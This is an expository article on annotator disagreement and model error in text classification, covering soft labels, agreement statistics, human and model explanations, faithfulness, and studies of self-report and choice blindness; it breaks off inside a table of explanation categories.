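# What explanations reveal about annotator disagreement and model error in text classification

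## Labels, disagreement and the forms an explanation takes

Text classification means sorting texts into predefined categories, such as spam and not spam. Programs that do this, called text classifiers, mostly learn from examples that human annotators have labelled. Annotators often disagree about which label a text should get, and classifiers make mistakes. Researchers can obtain reasons for the labels from both, though of very different kinds, and use them to study why these disagreements and mistakes occur.

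To build a classifier, developers collect texts, have several annotators label each one, and usually reduce the votes to a single label per text. They set some of the texts aside for testing and train the model on the rest. During training, the model computes a probability for each category, and the training procedure adjusts the model's weights to make the annotators' choice more probable. Accuracy is the share of test texts on which the model's most probable category matches the human label. Developers score large language models the same way, even when they only prompt them and do no further training. An "error" is any mismatch with the human label, even if that label is questionable.

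Natural language inference (NLI) is one of two tasks that recur in this research. An annotator reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or leaves it open ("neutral"). Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015) introduced SNLI, a collection of 570,000 such pairs, in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*. They showed crowd workers the caption of a photo without the photo, and the workers wrote one sentence that was definitely true of the scene, one that might be true and one that was definitely false.

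The other task is hate speech detection, often with three classes: hate speech, offensive and normal. *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection* (Eilertsen, Bjørgfinsdóttir and colleagues, 2025) defines offensive language as confrontational, rude or aggressive, and hate speech as language that targets people for their social identity. Annotators can therefore easily disagree about what counts as a social identity and what counts as targeting it.

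### From votes to labels

In an invented example, three annotators label the post "People from across the river would steal the coins off a dead man's eyes!!!" as hate speech, offensive or normal. Two choose hate speech. The third chooses offensive, perhaps because she doesn't consider living across the river a social identity. The majority label is hate speech. The soft label keeps the distribution of votes: two thirds hate speech, one third offensive and zero normal.

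Keeping only the majority label makes this post look the same as one on which all three annotators agreed, and discards both the rival label and the record of who chose it. Items with no majority are usually dropped, so some of the most contested items are never used in testing. Bowman and colleagues collected five votes each for about a tenth of their pairs and required three matching votes for a "gold" label; about 2% of pairs had none, and they left those out of training and evaluation. Mathew, Saha and colleagues (2020), in *HateXplain*, set aside 919 of 20,148 posts because the three annotators had chosen three different classes. *Lost in Inference* (2024), which revisits NLI as a test for large language models, keeps the same exclusion.

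A soft label changes what counts as a good prediction. Xu, Theune and Braun (2024), in *Leveraging Annotator Disagreement for Text Classification*, trained classifiers on vote distributions and scored them by cross-entropy, $-\sum_k p_k \ln q_k$, where $p_k$ is the share of votes for category $k$ and $q_k$ is the model's probability for it. Suppose one model gives the river post 0.98 for hate speech and 0.01 for each other class, while a second gives 0.65 for hate speech, 0.30 for offensive and 0.05 for normal. Both pick the majority label, so they are equally accurate on this post. Their cross-entropies are 1.55 and 0.69, where lower is better and a perfect match with the votes would score 0.64. The first model scores worse because it is nearly certain about a post that divided the annotators.

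A majority among three or five votes is also unreliable. Nie, Zhou and Bansal (2020), in *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference*, gathered 100 new labels for each of 3,113 NLI items on which only three of the original five labels had matched the majority. The majority changed for 25% of the items from SNLI and 32% of those from MNLI, a companion dataset with more varied sources. One premise describes a woman on a bench wearing headphones, and the hypothesis is that she is listening to music. Three of the original five annotators chose entailment, but 93 of the 100 new annotators chose neutral. Other items stayed split. When the premise described a person gliding under a huge parachute at sunrise and the hypothesis was that the person was "falling to safety", the new annotators split evenly between entailment and neutral. *Decoupling the Effect of Chain-of-Thought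 Reasoning* (2026) still uses these label distributions to test how closely current models match human opinion.

### Agreement beyond chance

The obvious summary of disagreement in a dataset, the percentage of items on which two annotators agree, is misleading when one label dominates. *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics* (Artstein and Poesio, 2008) gives the example of a dialogue in which 95% of the utterances are statements and 5% are requests. Two people who label at random in those proportions will agree on about 90.5% of the utterances, so a raw agreement of 90% would be slightly worse than chance.

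Cohen's kappa corrects for this. With $A_o$ for the observed agreement and $A_e$ for the agreement expected by chance,

$$\kappa = \frac{A_o - A_e}{1 - A_e}.$$

In Artstein and Poesio's worked example, two annotators sort 100 utterances into statements and requests. Both choose "statement" for 20 and "request" for 50, so observed agreement, $A_o$, is 0.70. The first annotator uses "statement" 30% of the time and the second 40%, so they would agree by chance on $0.3 \times 0.4 + 0.7 \times 0.6 = 0.54$ of the items. Kappa, the share of the possible agreement beyond chance that they achieved, is $(0.70 - 0.54) / (1 - 0.54)$, or about 0.35.

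Krippendorff's alpha is $\alpha = 1 - D_o/D_e$, where $D_o$ is the observed disagreement and $D_e$ is the disagreement expected by chance. For the same hundred utterances, it is 0.34. Alpha can handle any number of annotators and missing votes, and it lets the researcher decide how far apart two labels are. For example, a researcher could treat a disagreement between "hate speech" and "offensive" as smaller than one between "hate speech" and "normal". When annotators can give an item several labels, the MASI distance between two label sets is 1 minus the product of their overlap and a weight. The overlap is the number of shared labels divided by the number of labels in either set. The weight is 1 if the sets are identical, 2/3 if one contains the other, 1/3 if they only partly overlap and 0 if they share no labels.

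Bowman and colleagues report a kappa for more than two annotators of 0.70 on SNLI, with the lowest agreement, 0.60, on the neutral label. *Disagreeing Rationales* (2026) reports an alpha of 0.42 for the HateXplain posts. It also reports 0.75 for a set of Portuguese comments on politicians, but two experts labeled those comments by choosing between two options, so the difference may not reflect how hard the texts are.

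None of these numbers shows why annotators agree or disagree. Artstein and Poesio read low consistency as a sign that some annotators are wrong or that the labelling scheme does not suit the data. They add that high agreement does not guarantee truth, because two observers may share a prejudice. The common remedy for low agreement is more instruction. In *X-MuTeST* (2026), a multilingual hate speech benchmark, agreement rose after annotators attended extra guidance sessions and annotated the data again. They may have stopped making mistakes or learned to drop defensible readings, and alpha and kappa would rise in either case.

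### Variation and error

In *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, Plank (2022) gave the name "human label variation" to disagreement in which more than one label is plausible, whether because the text is ambiguous, the question is subjective or several answers are correct. Plank prefers "variation" to "disagreement" because "disagreement" implies that the views cannot all hold. The term excludes annotation errors, such as slips of attention.

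Plank objects to the use of a single gold label at every stage of the process. Datasets store one label per item, developers train models to predict it, and evaluators score models on how well they reproduce it. She notes that even researchers who trained on soft labels mostly scored their models against majority labels. She sorts responses to label variation into two groups. One resolves the variation, by voting or by discarding items with low agreement, while the other keeps the separate votes and learns from them. Plank concedes that the votes kept by the second group include errors, and she considered telling errors from genuine variation a largely neglected problem.

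Votes alone are not enough to tell variation from error, as an example discussed by Bowman and colleagues shows. The premise is that a boat sank in the Pacific Ocean, and the hypothesis is that a boat sank in the Atlantic Ocean. An annotator who takes both sentences to describe the same event should answer contradiction, and one who does not should answer neutral. A third may also answer neutral, but only by clicking the wrong button. If an annotation error is a label given for an invalid reason, the second vote is variation and the third is an error, yet both appear in the data as neutral. Annotators can also agree on a label for different reasons, which Jiang, Tan and de Marneffe (2023) found in *Ecologically Valid Explanations for Label Variation in NLI* and call within-label variation.

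### Four forms of explanation

The reasons that researchers collect or compute come in four forms. For the river post they might look like this:

| Form | Source | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Rationale | Annotator | Highlights "People from across the river" and "steal" |
| Free-text explanation | Annotator | "It calls everyone in a community a thief." |
| Attribution | A calculation on the model | "steal" 0.41, "river" 0.22, "coins" 0.03 |
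| Self-explanation | A language model, about its own answer | "The post makes a sweeping accusation against a group, so I label it hate speech." |

Rationales were first used in the field as a training aid. Zaidan, Eisner and Piatko (2007), in *Using "Annotator Rationales" to Improve Machine Learning for Text Categorization*, wanted classifiers to learn from fewer labelled texts. They asked annotators to highlight the words in film reviews that indicated whether someone should see the film. They then made copies of each training review, each with one highlighted passage deleted, and trained the classifier to be less confident about the copies than about the original. Accuracy rose from 88.5% to 92.2%. Highlighting roughly doubled the annotation time for three of the four annotators. Zaidan and colleagues considered this little extra work, and explained it by supposing that annotators must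 find such passages anyway to choose a label. That is a substantial assumption about how people reach a judgement, and annotation times alone cannot establish it.

The same paper contains an early hint that rationales could help researchers study the labels. Two annotators chose labels and rationales for the same reviews. One highlighted four passages as grounds for a positive label, and the other highlighted all or part of each as grounds for a negative one. One such passage began "Even with its numerous flaws, the movie all comes together". Zaidan and colleagues could call the negative labels incorrect because the reviewers had also given numerical ratings, but hateful posts come with no such ratings from their authors. By 2024, when Herrewijnen, Nguyen and colleagues published the survey *Human-annotated rationales and explainable text classification*, researchers were also collecting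 annotators' reasons in order to study the labels themselves and to trace disagreement to annotator bias or ambiguous instructions. The survey also uses "rationale" for written comments and model outputs, although the term originally meant only highlighted words.

A free-text explanation can mention things the text doesn't state, such as an assumption about which boat sank. This makes explanations harder to compare across annotators, and they may take longer to write. What an explanation reveals also depends on whose label it explains. Many datasets give annotators an existing "correct" label and ask why it holds, so their answers justify the label but don't show why anyone chose it. *Understanding and Predicting Human Label Variation in Natural Language Inference through Explanation* (2023) calls an explanation ecologically valid only if the same person supplied both the label and the reason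 for it.

Attributions are word scores computed from the model, without an annotator. LIME, a widely used method, deletes random subsets of words from the text, records the model's probability for each shortened version, and fits a weighted sum to the results. The weights become the words' scores. Other methods use gradients (how sharply the output changes with small changes in the input) or attention weights (the numbers by which a model mixes information from different words). Herrewijnen and colleagues stress that methods like LIME approximate the model from outside. Many of these methods also assume that each word contributes independently of the others, which fits phrases like "not great" poorly because "not" changes the meaning of "great".

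A researcher gets a self-explanation by asking a language model to give its reasons before or after its answer. The result reads like an annotator's free-text explanation, but according to the survey, it is unresolved whether it describes the computation behind the answer.

### Plausibility and faithfulness

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, define plausibility as how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness as how accurately it reflects the model's actual reasoning process. A classifier might label the river post hate speech because of its three exclamation marks, which happened to be common in the hateful posts of its training data. Such a feature is a shortcut, meaning that it predicts the label in training but is not a proper reason for it. If a second program, trained to imitate human explanations, then produced the sentence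 "accuses a whole community of theft", readers would find it convincing even though it is false as an account of the classifier. Most readers would think an attribution with all its weight on the exclamation marks absurd, but it would be faithful.

An unfaithful explanation is more dangerous when it is convincing. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a judge who relies on a model's prediction of reoffending and mistakes a plausible but unfaithful explanation for the model's actual reasons. According to *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020), plausibility does not depend on whether the model was correct or the explanation faithful. People therefore cannot test faithfulness by reading the explanation, and a close match with human rationales is evidence only of plausibility. Tests of faithfulness have to change the model or its input, for example by deleting the words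 the explanation marks as important and checking whether the prediction changes. Jacovi and Goldberg also want faithfulness treated as a matter of degree, since any explanation simplifies, and *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) adopts that view along with their definitions.

In real systems too, attention can match human rationales much more closely without a comparable gain in faithfulness. Eilertsen and colleagues trained a hate speech classifier to focus its attention on the words annotators had highlighted. Its attention scored 0.539 for overlap with human rationales, against 0.130 for a comparable model without that training. On a standard measure of faithfulness, the average drop in the model's confidence when the high-attention words are deleted, it scored slightly lower, at 0.417 against 0.447. It improved on a second measure, based on keeping only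 those words.

### When a model error is a disagreement

If a classifier labels the river post offensive, its answer is marked wrong, although one annotator in three gave the same answer. Cases like this can make up much of a model's measured error on a benchmark. Nie and colleagues sorted their items by how evenly the hundred votes were divided and tested the leading models of 2020. Accuracy fell from about 0.9 on the items with the most agreement to about 0.5 on those with the least. To test people in the same way, they had a new group of annotators give another hundred labels to each of 200 items per dataset. On the MNLI items, the new majority matched the original label only 66% of the time, about the same as the 67% that RoBERTa-large, one of the best models in the comparison, scored against the original labels on the full set.

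However, a model that gives the same label as a dissenting annotator may still have reached it for a bad reason. The annotator who called the river post offensive doubted that its targets were an identity group. A classifier might choose the same label because the word "steal" was common in the offensive posts in its training data. Only the reasons could show that the annotator's label rests on a defensible reading and the classifier's on a shortcut.

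## Why a stated reason may not be the actual reason

The dissenting annotator can tell a researcher why she labelled the river post offensive, and a language model can explain its own label just as fluently. In both cases, the stated reason may not be what actually produced the label. Some reasons for doubt apply only to people and others only to models. The first doubt about people concerns what researchers ask them for.

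### Three things called an explanation

*On the Diversity and Limits of Human Explanations* (Tan, 2021) sorts the explanations that researchers collect into three types: proximal mechanisms, evidence and procedures. A proximal mechanism explains how the label follows from the text. In one of Tan's examples, a fact-checking classifier decides whether a passage supports the claim that the album *No Way Out* came out in 1997. The passage introduces the album and continues, "It was released on July 1, 1997". The mechanism is that "it" refers to the album and the date modifies "released". Evidence is only the part of the text that bears on the label, which here is the sentence introducing the album and the sentence giving its release date. A procedure is a rule that someone could apply without further thought. For instance, to decide whether a sentence describes two people as married, one could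 check whether "and his wife" appears between their names.

Rationales are evidence in this sense, and Tan argues that evidence alone does not explain a label, because it leaves out how the words lead to it. Two annotators could both highlight "People from across the river", one because the post attacks a whole group and the other because the group is only a neighbourhood. Written explanations can include this reasoning, but they often don't. Tan quotes examples from e-SNLI, which adds written explanations to the SNLI pairs. In one, the premise describes men in green hats who seem to be attending a festival, the hypothesis is that men are attending a festival, and the explanation, "The men are attending the festival", only restates the hypothesis.

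What annotators highlight also depends on how researchers word the request. Zaidan and colleagues asked for the most important words that would tell someone to see the film, while another sentiment project asked for all words that reflect the sentiment. A mild compliment might be highlighted in the second project but not the first, even if it influenced both groups of annotators equally. When the label is "no personal attack", the reason is the absence of an attack, so annotators have nothing to highlight.

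Tan also doubts that people who can label a text can always explain the label. Most drivers can predict that a car will start when they turn the key, but few can explain why it does. Similarly, an annotator may reliably recognise hateful posts without a worked-out view of what makes a post hateful. If a researcher demands a reason, the annotator has to construct one. Tan points out that people also explain wrong labels, so the mere existence of an explanation is no sign that the label is right.

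### What people know about their own judgements

Psychologists have tested whether people can identify what influenced them. In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) asked 52 passers-by to pick the best of four pairs of nylon stockings, which were in fact identical. People chose the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost, but nobody mentioned position as a reason, and when interviewers suggested it, nearly everyone denied that it had affected their choice.

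A lesser-known study in the same paper is closer to text annotation. Nisbett and Wilson had 152 students read a scene from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunken mother accidentally lets her baby drown. Some read the whole scene, and others read it without a passage about the baby's messy crib, without a physical description of the baby, or without both. The cuts had no detectable effect on the emotional impact the students reported. Yet 86% of the students who had read the crib passage said it had increased the impact. If they had been highlighting the reasons for their rating, they would presumably have highlighted that passage, and the rationale would have been wrong.

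Nisbett and Wilson argue that people explain a judgement by working out what would plausibly lead someone to it, rather than by remembering how they reached it. In an experiment by Nisbett and Bellows, women read a file on a job applicant and judged how intelligent, sympathetic and flexible she was and how much they liked her. The experimenters varied five details between readers, such as whether the applicant had spilled coffee on the interviewer's desk, so that they could measure each detail's real effect. The readers' reports of what had influenced them correlated with the real effects at 0.94 for intelligence, but at −0.31 for liking, 0.14 for sympathy and 0.11 for flexibility. People who never saw the file and only guessed how such details would affect a judgement were about as accurate as the readers on each of the four.

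Nisbett and Wilson conclude that a correct report is evidence of self-knowledge only if it is more accurate than an outsider's guess. They think people accurately reported what influenced their judgments of someone's intelligence because the culture has clear rules about what counts as a sign of it. Annotation guidelines are also rules of this kind. An annotator who has learned that hate speech means attacking people for their social identity will cite social identity as her reason. She may often be right, but someone who had read only the guidelines could have given the same reason.

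These studies have weaknesses, several of which Nisbett and Wilson acknowledge. They deliberately looked for situations in which people would be wrong. The people choosing stockings may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish. In some studies, the reason participants gave may have mattered more than the factor the experimenters manipulated.

### Reasons for choices that people never made

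*Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2005) describes an experiment that can show that a particular person's explanation is false, which comparisons between groups can't do. The researchers showed 120 people fifteen pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. After some of the choices, the experimenter handed the person the chosen photograph and asked why they had chosen it. In three of the fifteen trials, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the rejected photograph instead.

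Participants noticed the swap immediately in only 46 of 354 swapped trials, or 13%. Counting every later sign of detection, they noticed in no more than 26%. Raters who did not know which trials had been swapped found the reasons equally detailed, emotional and confident in swapped and unswapped trials. Some participants cited features that only the wrong face had, such as dark hair when they had chosen a blonde woman. Others gave reasons that could only apply to their original choice. One participant gave a smile as a reason while looking at a picture of a solemn woman. So explanations sometimes included the real reason for the choice, even when the participant had not noticed the swap.

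Johansson told the British Psychological Society's research digest that interviews afterwards had ruled out the possibility that some participants noticed but were too polite to say so. The effect, which the experimenters call choice blindness, occurs with jams and teas as well as faces. When Hall and colleagues (2010) swapped these products in *Magic at the Marketplace*, tasters detected no more than a third of the swaps.

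Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, repeated the experiment with text annotation. Fifty annotators read pairs of AI-written answers, picked the better one and explained their choice. On four trials per annotator, the explanation page presented the rejected answer as the chosen one. Annotators failed to detect 91% of the 200 swaps. One annotator, who had compared two answers about why people associate the planet Venus with the devil, was shown the rejected answer, which wrongly called Lucifer a planet, and praised it for "specific and accurate information". Wu is more cautious than Johansson about what participants knew. In a final questionnaire, some annotators described the swap although they had never objected to one, and Wu cites measurements of pupil size suggesting that some people in such experiments notice without saying so.

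Choice blindness shows that people can sincerely explain a choice they did not make. Their explanations of real choices may still be true, but the raters could not tell the two kinds of explanation apart, so detail and confidence don't indicate which explanations are true. Wu's result may also overstate the problem for classification, because the annotators were comparing two unfamiliar paragraphs and could see only one of them when they explained their choice. Annotators would probably find it easier to remember choosing a label such as "hate speech".

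### When self-reports are more reliable

In *Verbal Reports as Data*, Ericsson and Simon (1980) replied that people can report reliably on information they were paying attention to at the time. In their view, reports go wrong when researchers ask about something the person never attended to, so she has to infer an answer instead of remembering one. They also distinguish reports made during a task from those made afterwards, when memory has faded, and questions about a specific case from general ones such as "How did you do these tasks?" On this account, an annotator who considered whether living across the river is a social identity could report that accurately. But if the post looked mild because the one before it was much worse, and she never noticed the comparison, she could not report its influence.

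More recent experiments support self-report under favourable conditions. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) had people make 100 choices between rental homes or between films, each with nine attributes. Participants then reported how much weight they had given each attribute, and the researchers compared these reports with the weights that best fitted their choices. The average correlation was 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes and 0.57 in the study of films. Morris and colleagues argue that research from the 1970s and 1980s underestimated self-knowledge because it assumed that everyone weighs all the attributes, when many people use simpler methods.

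Morris and colleagues also ran the comparison with outsiders that Nisbett and Wilson had called for. Observers saw all of a participant's choices and earned a bonus for working out the weights. The participants' own reports still explained two to five times as much of the variation in the fitted weights as the observers' did. This is good evidence that people know something about their own choices that an observer can't infer. But the researchers had told participants in advance to pay attention to how they chose, gave them a fixed list of attributes to rate, and asked about a pattern across a hundred choices. An annotator usually explains one label at a time, without such a list, and often doesn't know beforehand that she will have to explain it.

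*Telling Just What We Know* (2025), a philosophical reply to sceptics, argues that they look for the wrong thing because introspection is supposed to reveal the process of deciding, whereas the position of the stockings is a cause of that process. This distinction may defend introspection, but it is less useful for studying disagreement. If two annotators disagree because they read the posts in a different order, the researcher needs to know about the order, whether or not it was part of their deliberation.

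### Explaining someone else's label

These experiments all asked people about judgements they had made, or believed they had made. Rationale datasets typically have annotators justify a label they are given instead, as Jakobsen, Cabello and Søgaard note in *Being Right for Whose Right Reasons?* (2023). Such an annotator has no decision of her own to report, so, like Nisbett and Wilson's outsiders, she can only guess what would plausibly lead to the judgement. The method also hides disagreement. If the gold label for the river post is hate speech, an annotator who would have called it offensive has to argue for hate speech, and her own reason is never recorded. Jakobsen and colleagues therefore let annotators choose the labels they then justified.

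An ecologically valid explanation avoids both problems, but the annotator may still compose the reason after choosing the label. Jiang and colleagues asked annotators to choose a label and then write an explanation that provided new information, referred to specific parts of the sentences and did not simply repeat them. These instructions make the explanations more informative, but they may also prompt an annotator to add considerations she had not thought of when she chose the label. She may also have a motive to replace her real reason with a more respectable one. Tan cites research on admissions decisions in which people used legitimate information to justify preferences based on race. An annotator who is lenient towards insults against a group she dislikes could cite the definition of hate speech to justify her label, and might believe that this was her reason.

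### Why a convincing explanation of a model proves little

Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people cannot judge whether an explanation is faithful to a model's actual reasoning, because anyone who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. They also object to testing faithfulness against human-provided labels. An explanation method should work equally well for right and wrong predictions, but comparing explanations with the correct answer favours those that describe what the model should have done.

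Even an explanation that helps its users may be unfaithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would learn to trust predictions with sensible-looking highlights and would make better decisions, even though the highlights had nothing to do with how the model made any of its predictions.

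More than one explanation may also fit everything a model does. For example, XOR is a function of two inputs that outputs 1 when exactly one of them is 1. A program can compute it by checking whether at least one input is 1 and then ruling out the case where both are. It can also check for "the first without the second" and "the second without the first", and accept either. The two methods give the same output for every possible input but use different intermediate steps, so no record of inputs and outputs could show which one a program uses.

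Looking inside the program does not always show which explanation of its output is correct. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a very small neural network, with two hidden layers of three neurons each, to compute XOR. They then tested whether candidate algorithms matched its internal workings. In one test, they changed the value of an intermediate step in the algorithm, made the corresponding change to the neurons and checked whether the two outputs still agreed. Two different algorithms passed perfectly in the same network, and each matched several different sets of neurons. Méloux and colleagues call such explanations incompatible because they have the same purpose and simplify the network in the same way but describe different computations. They use the statistical term "not identifiable" for an explanation when more than one meets the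 standards for validity.

Méloux and colleagues studied tiny networks and simple logical functions, not text classifiers, so that they could check every candidate explanation. The problem is unlikely to disappear in larger networks, which offer more places for rival explanations to fit, but its practical importance for text classification is unknown. It matters less for claims about which inputs affect the output. Both ways of computing XOR, for example, depend on both inputs. Similarly, a researcher could show that the exclamation marks in the river post make a classifier more likely to label it hate speech without knowing which internal computation is responsible.

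### Available reasons and causal reasons

A stated reason can support two claims. The weaker claim is that someone could defensibly choose the label for that reason. The stronger claim is that the reason caused this annotator or model to choose the label. Nearly all the evidence against stated reasons concerns the stronger claim.

Suppose an annotator labels the pair about the sunken boat neutral and writes that the two sentences may describe different events. Anyone can check that reading against the sentences, regardless of when she thought of it. If it holds up, neutral is a defensible label, and the disagreement on this item is not merely the result of mistakes. But an annotator who clicked neutral by accident could write the same sentence if later asked to explain her answer. Her explanation would still be good evidence that the label is defensible, but it would be misleading evidence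 about why she voted for it. A researcher who treats every vote with a good explanation as genuine variation will therefore miss some errors. A model's self-explanation may likewise contain a sound argument for a label that the model predicted because of a shortcut.

To support the claim that a stated reason caused a label, researchers have to change the supposed cause and see whether the label changes. For example, an annotator might label a post about people who live across the river offensive rather than hate speech, and explain that living there is not a social identity. If that is her actual reason, annotators who share her view should be more likely to choose hate speech for a version that names an ethnic group. Her reason should also predict her labels for other posts about neighbourhoods better than reasons that outsiders guess from the post and her label. Asking her to think aloud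 while she decides would leave less room for inventing a reason afterwards, but it may also change her label. Models are easier to test because researchers can run the same model on hundreds of edited versions of a post, or train one on data in which they have planted the cause.

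## Written reasons for disagreement in natural language inference

A written reason may not be what caused a label, but it can show which reading of the text would justify that label. Researchers have used this particularly in NLI, where people can read the same two short sentences and still disagree. Their studies build on work in which two linguists tried to infer the reasons for disagreement from the sentences and the annotators' votes alone.

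### What the linguists expected

Jiang and de Marneffe (2022), in *Investigating Reasons for Disagreement in Natural Language Inference*, sorted the likely sources of disagreement in 510 MNLI items into ten categories. Nie and colleagues had collected 100 labels for each of 450 items, and the other 60 had no majority among their original five votes.

Five of these categories concern the meaning of the sentences. A word can be vague, so annotators may disagree about whether a venue that holds 40,000 people "holds many people". A sentence can imply something without stating it, as "some students came" implies that not all of them did. It can also presuppose something, as the question "What changed?" presupposes that something did. Some hypotheses are likely but not certain. If a character says "It's absurd" and Sir James nods, he probably agrees. The fifth category covers garbled or incomplete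 text.

Three more reasons concern gaps in the guidelines, which don't specify whether both sentences refer to the same people and events (as with the sunken boat), what time the hypothesis refers to, or how to label a hypothesis that is a question and so neither true nor false. The remaining two reasons are that annotators tend to choose entailment when the sentences share many words, and tend to overlook small additions. For example, one premise gives the percentage of a company's hospital beds that are empty, and the hypothesis repeats the figure but adds "said the report". The premise mentions no report, yet 97 of 100 annotators chose entailment. Only 7 chose entailment when a hypothesis about hiring windsurfing equipment added "all year round".

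Two annotators with graduate training in linguistics categorised 110 of the items separately, and their agreement was 0.69 (alpha with MASI distance). Likely but uncertain inferences were the most common category, with 165 items, followed by vague words, with 124.

Jiang and de Marneffe also pointed out that the same split in votes can arise in two ways. On the item about Sir James, 63 annotators chose entailment and 35 chose neutral. They may all have thought that he probably agrees, and differed only on whether "probably" was enough for entailment. On other items, annotators may each be certain of their answer but read the item differently. Jiang and de Marneffe suggested that written explanations could help tell these cases apart, and admitted that it was hard to know what the annotators with the two habits had been thinking.

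*From Disagreement to Understanding* (2025) adopts their categories but objects to treating disagreement as noise to explain away or resolve. It proposes that NLI systems represent the coexisting readings directly. To do that, researchers need to know which readings annotators have.

### Asking the annotators

Jiang and colleagues created LiveNLI, a dataset of annotators' explanations for 122 MNLI items, 110 of which come from the linguists' study. Forty-eight native English speakers took part, and each item received at least ten responses. For each item, annotators judged whether the hypothesis was most likely true, most likely false or could be either, explained their answer and highlighted the relevant words. Annotators who were unsure could choose several labels. The dataset is small partly because the researchers also wanted to use it to test GPT-3.

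Annotators chose only one label in 83% of responses. *Understanding and Predicting Human Label Variation in Natural Language Inference through Explanation*, an earlier version of the LiveNLI paper, concludes that much of the variation comes from differences between people rather than from individuals being unsure. The wording of the question weakens this conclusion, because someone who is 65% sure that Sir James agrees can answer "most likely true" without reporting the doubt.

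For each of the other 12 items, all five original annotators had chosen the same label. Jiang and colleagues had planned to use these items to catch careless workers, but had to abandon the plan because people gave good reasons for other labels. In one item, the premise says that wax models of river gods are on display in a museum, and the hypothesis is that thousands of people come to see them. The original annotators had all chosen neutral, but a LiveNLI annotator chose entailment because museums generally attract many people.

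### Answering different questions

In one LiveNLI item, the premise is that most pundits agree with George Stephanopoulos that only air strikes would be politically acceptable. The hypothesis is that he has a very large following among pundits because of this stance. The averaged labels were 40% entailment, 30% neutral and 30% contradiction, which looks like simple confusion.

The explanations are much more orderly. The hypothesis claims both that Stephanopoulos has a very large following and that his stance is the reason for it. One annotator chose entailment because "most pundits" could mean a very large following. Another also considered the size of the following but chose neutral, because "most" could mean two pundits out of three. A third also chose neutral, but because the following might have nothing to do with his stance. The annotator who chose contradiction argued that a single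 event wouldn't win anyone a large following overnight, so Stephanopoulos must have gained his earlier.

Jiang and colleagues interpret the "contradiction" answer here to mean that the annotator accepted that Stephanopoulos has a large following. If so, that annotator agreed on this point with the one who chose entailment, despite giving the opposite label. The two who chose neutral gave the same label but focused on different claims. The soft label shows neither the agreement on this point nor the difference in focus.

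The "question under discussion" is linguists' term for the question that a sentence is taken to answer. Jiang and colleagues found that annotators had answered different questions on 28 of the 122 items, which made this the third most common source of variation. They added it to the linguists' scheme as a new category and dropped the two categories for annotators' habits. The new scheme therefore treats an annotator who accepted "said the report" as judging what she took to be the sentence's main point, rather than as ignoring part of it.

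The explanations don't always show which diagnosis is right. An annotator who never noticed the words "due to his stance" would also write only about the size of the following. Researchers could find out by pointing to those words and asking whether she would keep her label.

### A weak match with the linguists

One of the LiveNLI researchers read the explanations for each item and assigned the item to one or more categories. All of the linguists' categories for meaning and guidelines appeared again, and probable inferences and vague words were still the most common. But the new categories matched the linguists' poorly on individual items, with an alpha of 0.30. The linguists had predicted the kinds of reasons annotators would give much better than which reasons would appear for a particular item.

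Some of this mismatch may come from the method. The category for different questions has no exact counterpart in the linguists' scheme, and the researcher assigned slightly more categories per item (1.33 against 1.22). One person made all the new assignments, so it is unknown how well a second reader of the same explanations would have agreed with them. Even so, 0.30 is far below the 0.69 between the two linguistically trained annotators. Their agreement shows that they could apply the scheme consistently, but not that they had identified why people chose their labels.

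Jiang and colleagues took 110 of the 122 items from those on which at most three of the five original annotators had agreed. Such items are far from typical, so 28 in 122 is not an estimate of how often people answer different questions in NLI generally.

### Six misreadings

In six responses, spread over three items, the explanation showed that the annotator had misread the sentences. All six labels differed from those in the other responses to the same item. These six responses make up about 0.4% of the dataset, which suggests that careless reading caused little of the disagreement.

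This probably underestimates annotation error. It includes only misreadings visible in the explanation, and a misclick may leave no trace there. Having to explain each answer may also have led annotators to notice and correct slips that would have stayed in a dataset without explanations.

The count also leaves out mistaken beliefs. One premise describes a metaphor devised by a "master manipulator", and the hypothesis is that the manipulator created the simile. An annotator chose entailment, reasoning that all metaphors are similes, which is false on the usual definitions. She had read both sentences correctly, so whether her label counts as variation or error depends on whether "invalid" reasons include false beliefs as well as misreadings of the text.

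Highlighted words can explain little about why annotators choose different labels. On the same item, three annotators highlighted only "metaphor" and "simile" but chose three different labels. One thought that metaphors are a kind of simile, another that they are different things, and the third that the manipulator could have created a simile as well. Across the dataset, annotators had low agreement on which words to highlight, with an average alpha of 0.22. Among annotators who had chosen the same label, alpha was only slightly higher, between 0.25 and 0.31.

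### The same label for different reasons

In the premise of another LiveNLI item, a speaker complains of being sick of winter because everything looks dead. The hypothesis is "I'm so sick of summer". Two annotators chose contradiction. One reasoned that the speaker was talking about winter, not summer. The other inferred that someone who hates winter because the plants are dead probably loves summer. Only the first explanation treats the two sentences as being about the same season.

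Jiang and colleagues found within-label variation like this in 16 of the 122 items, or about 13%. Explanations counted as different if they focused on different parts of the sentences or made different assumptions.

A much larger source of explanations is e-SNLI (Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2018). According to *NILE* (2020), workers received the correct label, highlighted words that could explain it and then wrote a sentence using those words. *Formal Proofs as Structured Explanations* (2023) notes that training items have one explanation each, while development and evaluation items have three. Although these explanations are not ecologically valid, the items with three show how differently people justify the same label.

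*LITEX* (2025) sorts such explanations into eight categories. The first six rely on the text and the last two on knowledge of the world:

| Category | What the explanation relies on | Example from e-SNLI |
|---|---|---|
| Coreference | Both sentences referring to the same person or thing | "The person biking in the hypothesis is the naked man." |
| Syntactic | A change of structure that keeps the meaning | The hypothesis about women walking downtown rephrases the premise |
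| Semantic | The meanings of words | "A red plaid hat is a specific type of hat." |
| Pragmatic | What a sentence implies beyond its literal wording | A girl who takes off her shoes becomes barefoot |
| Absence of mention | Information missing from the premise | "It does not say anything about there being a lake." |
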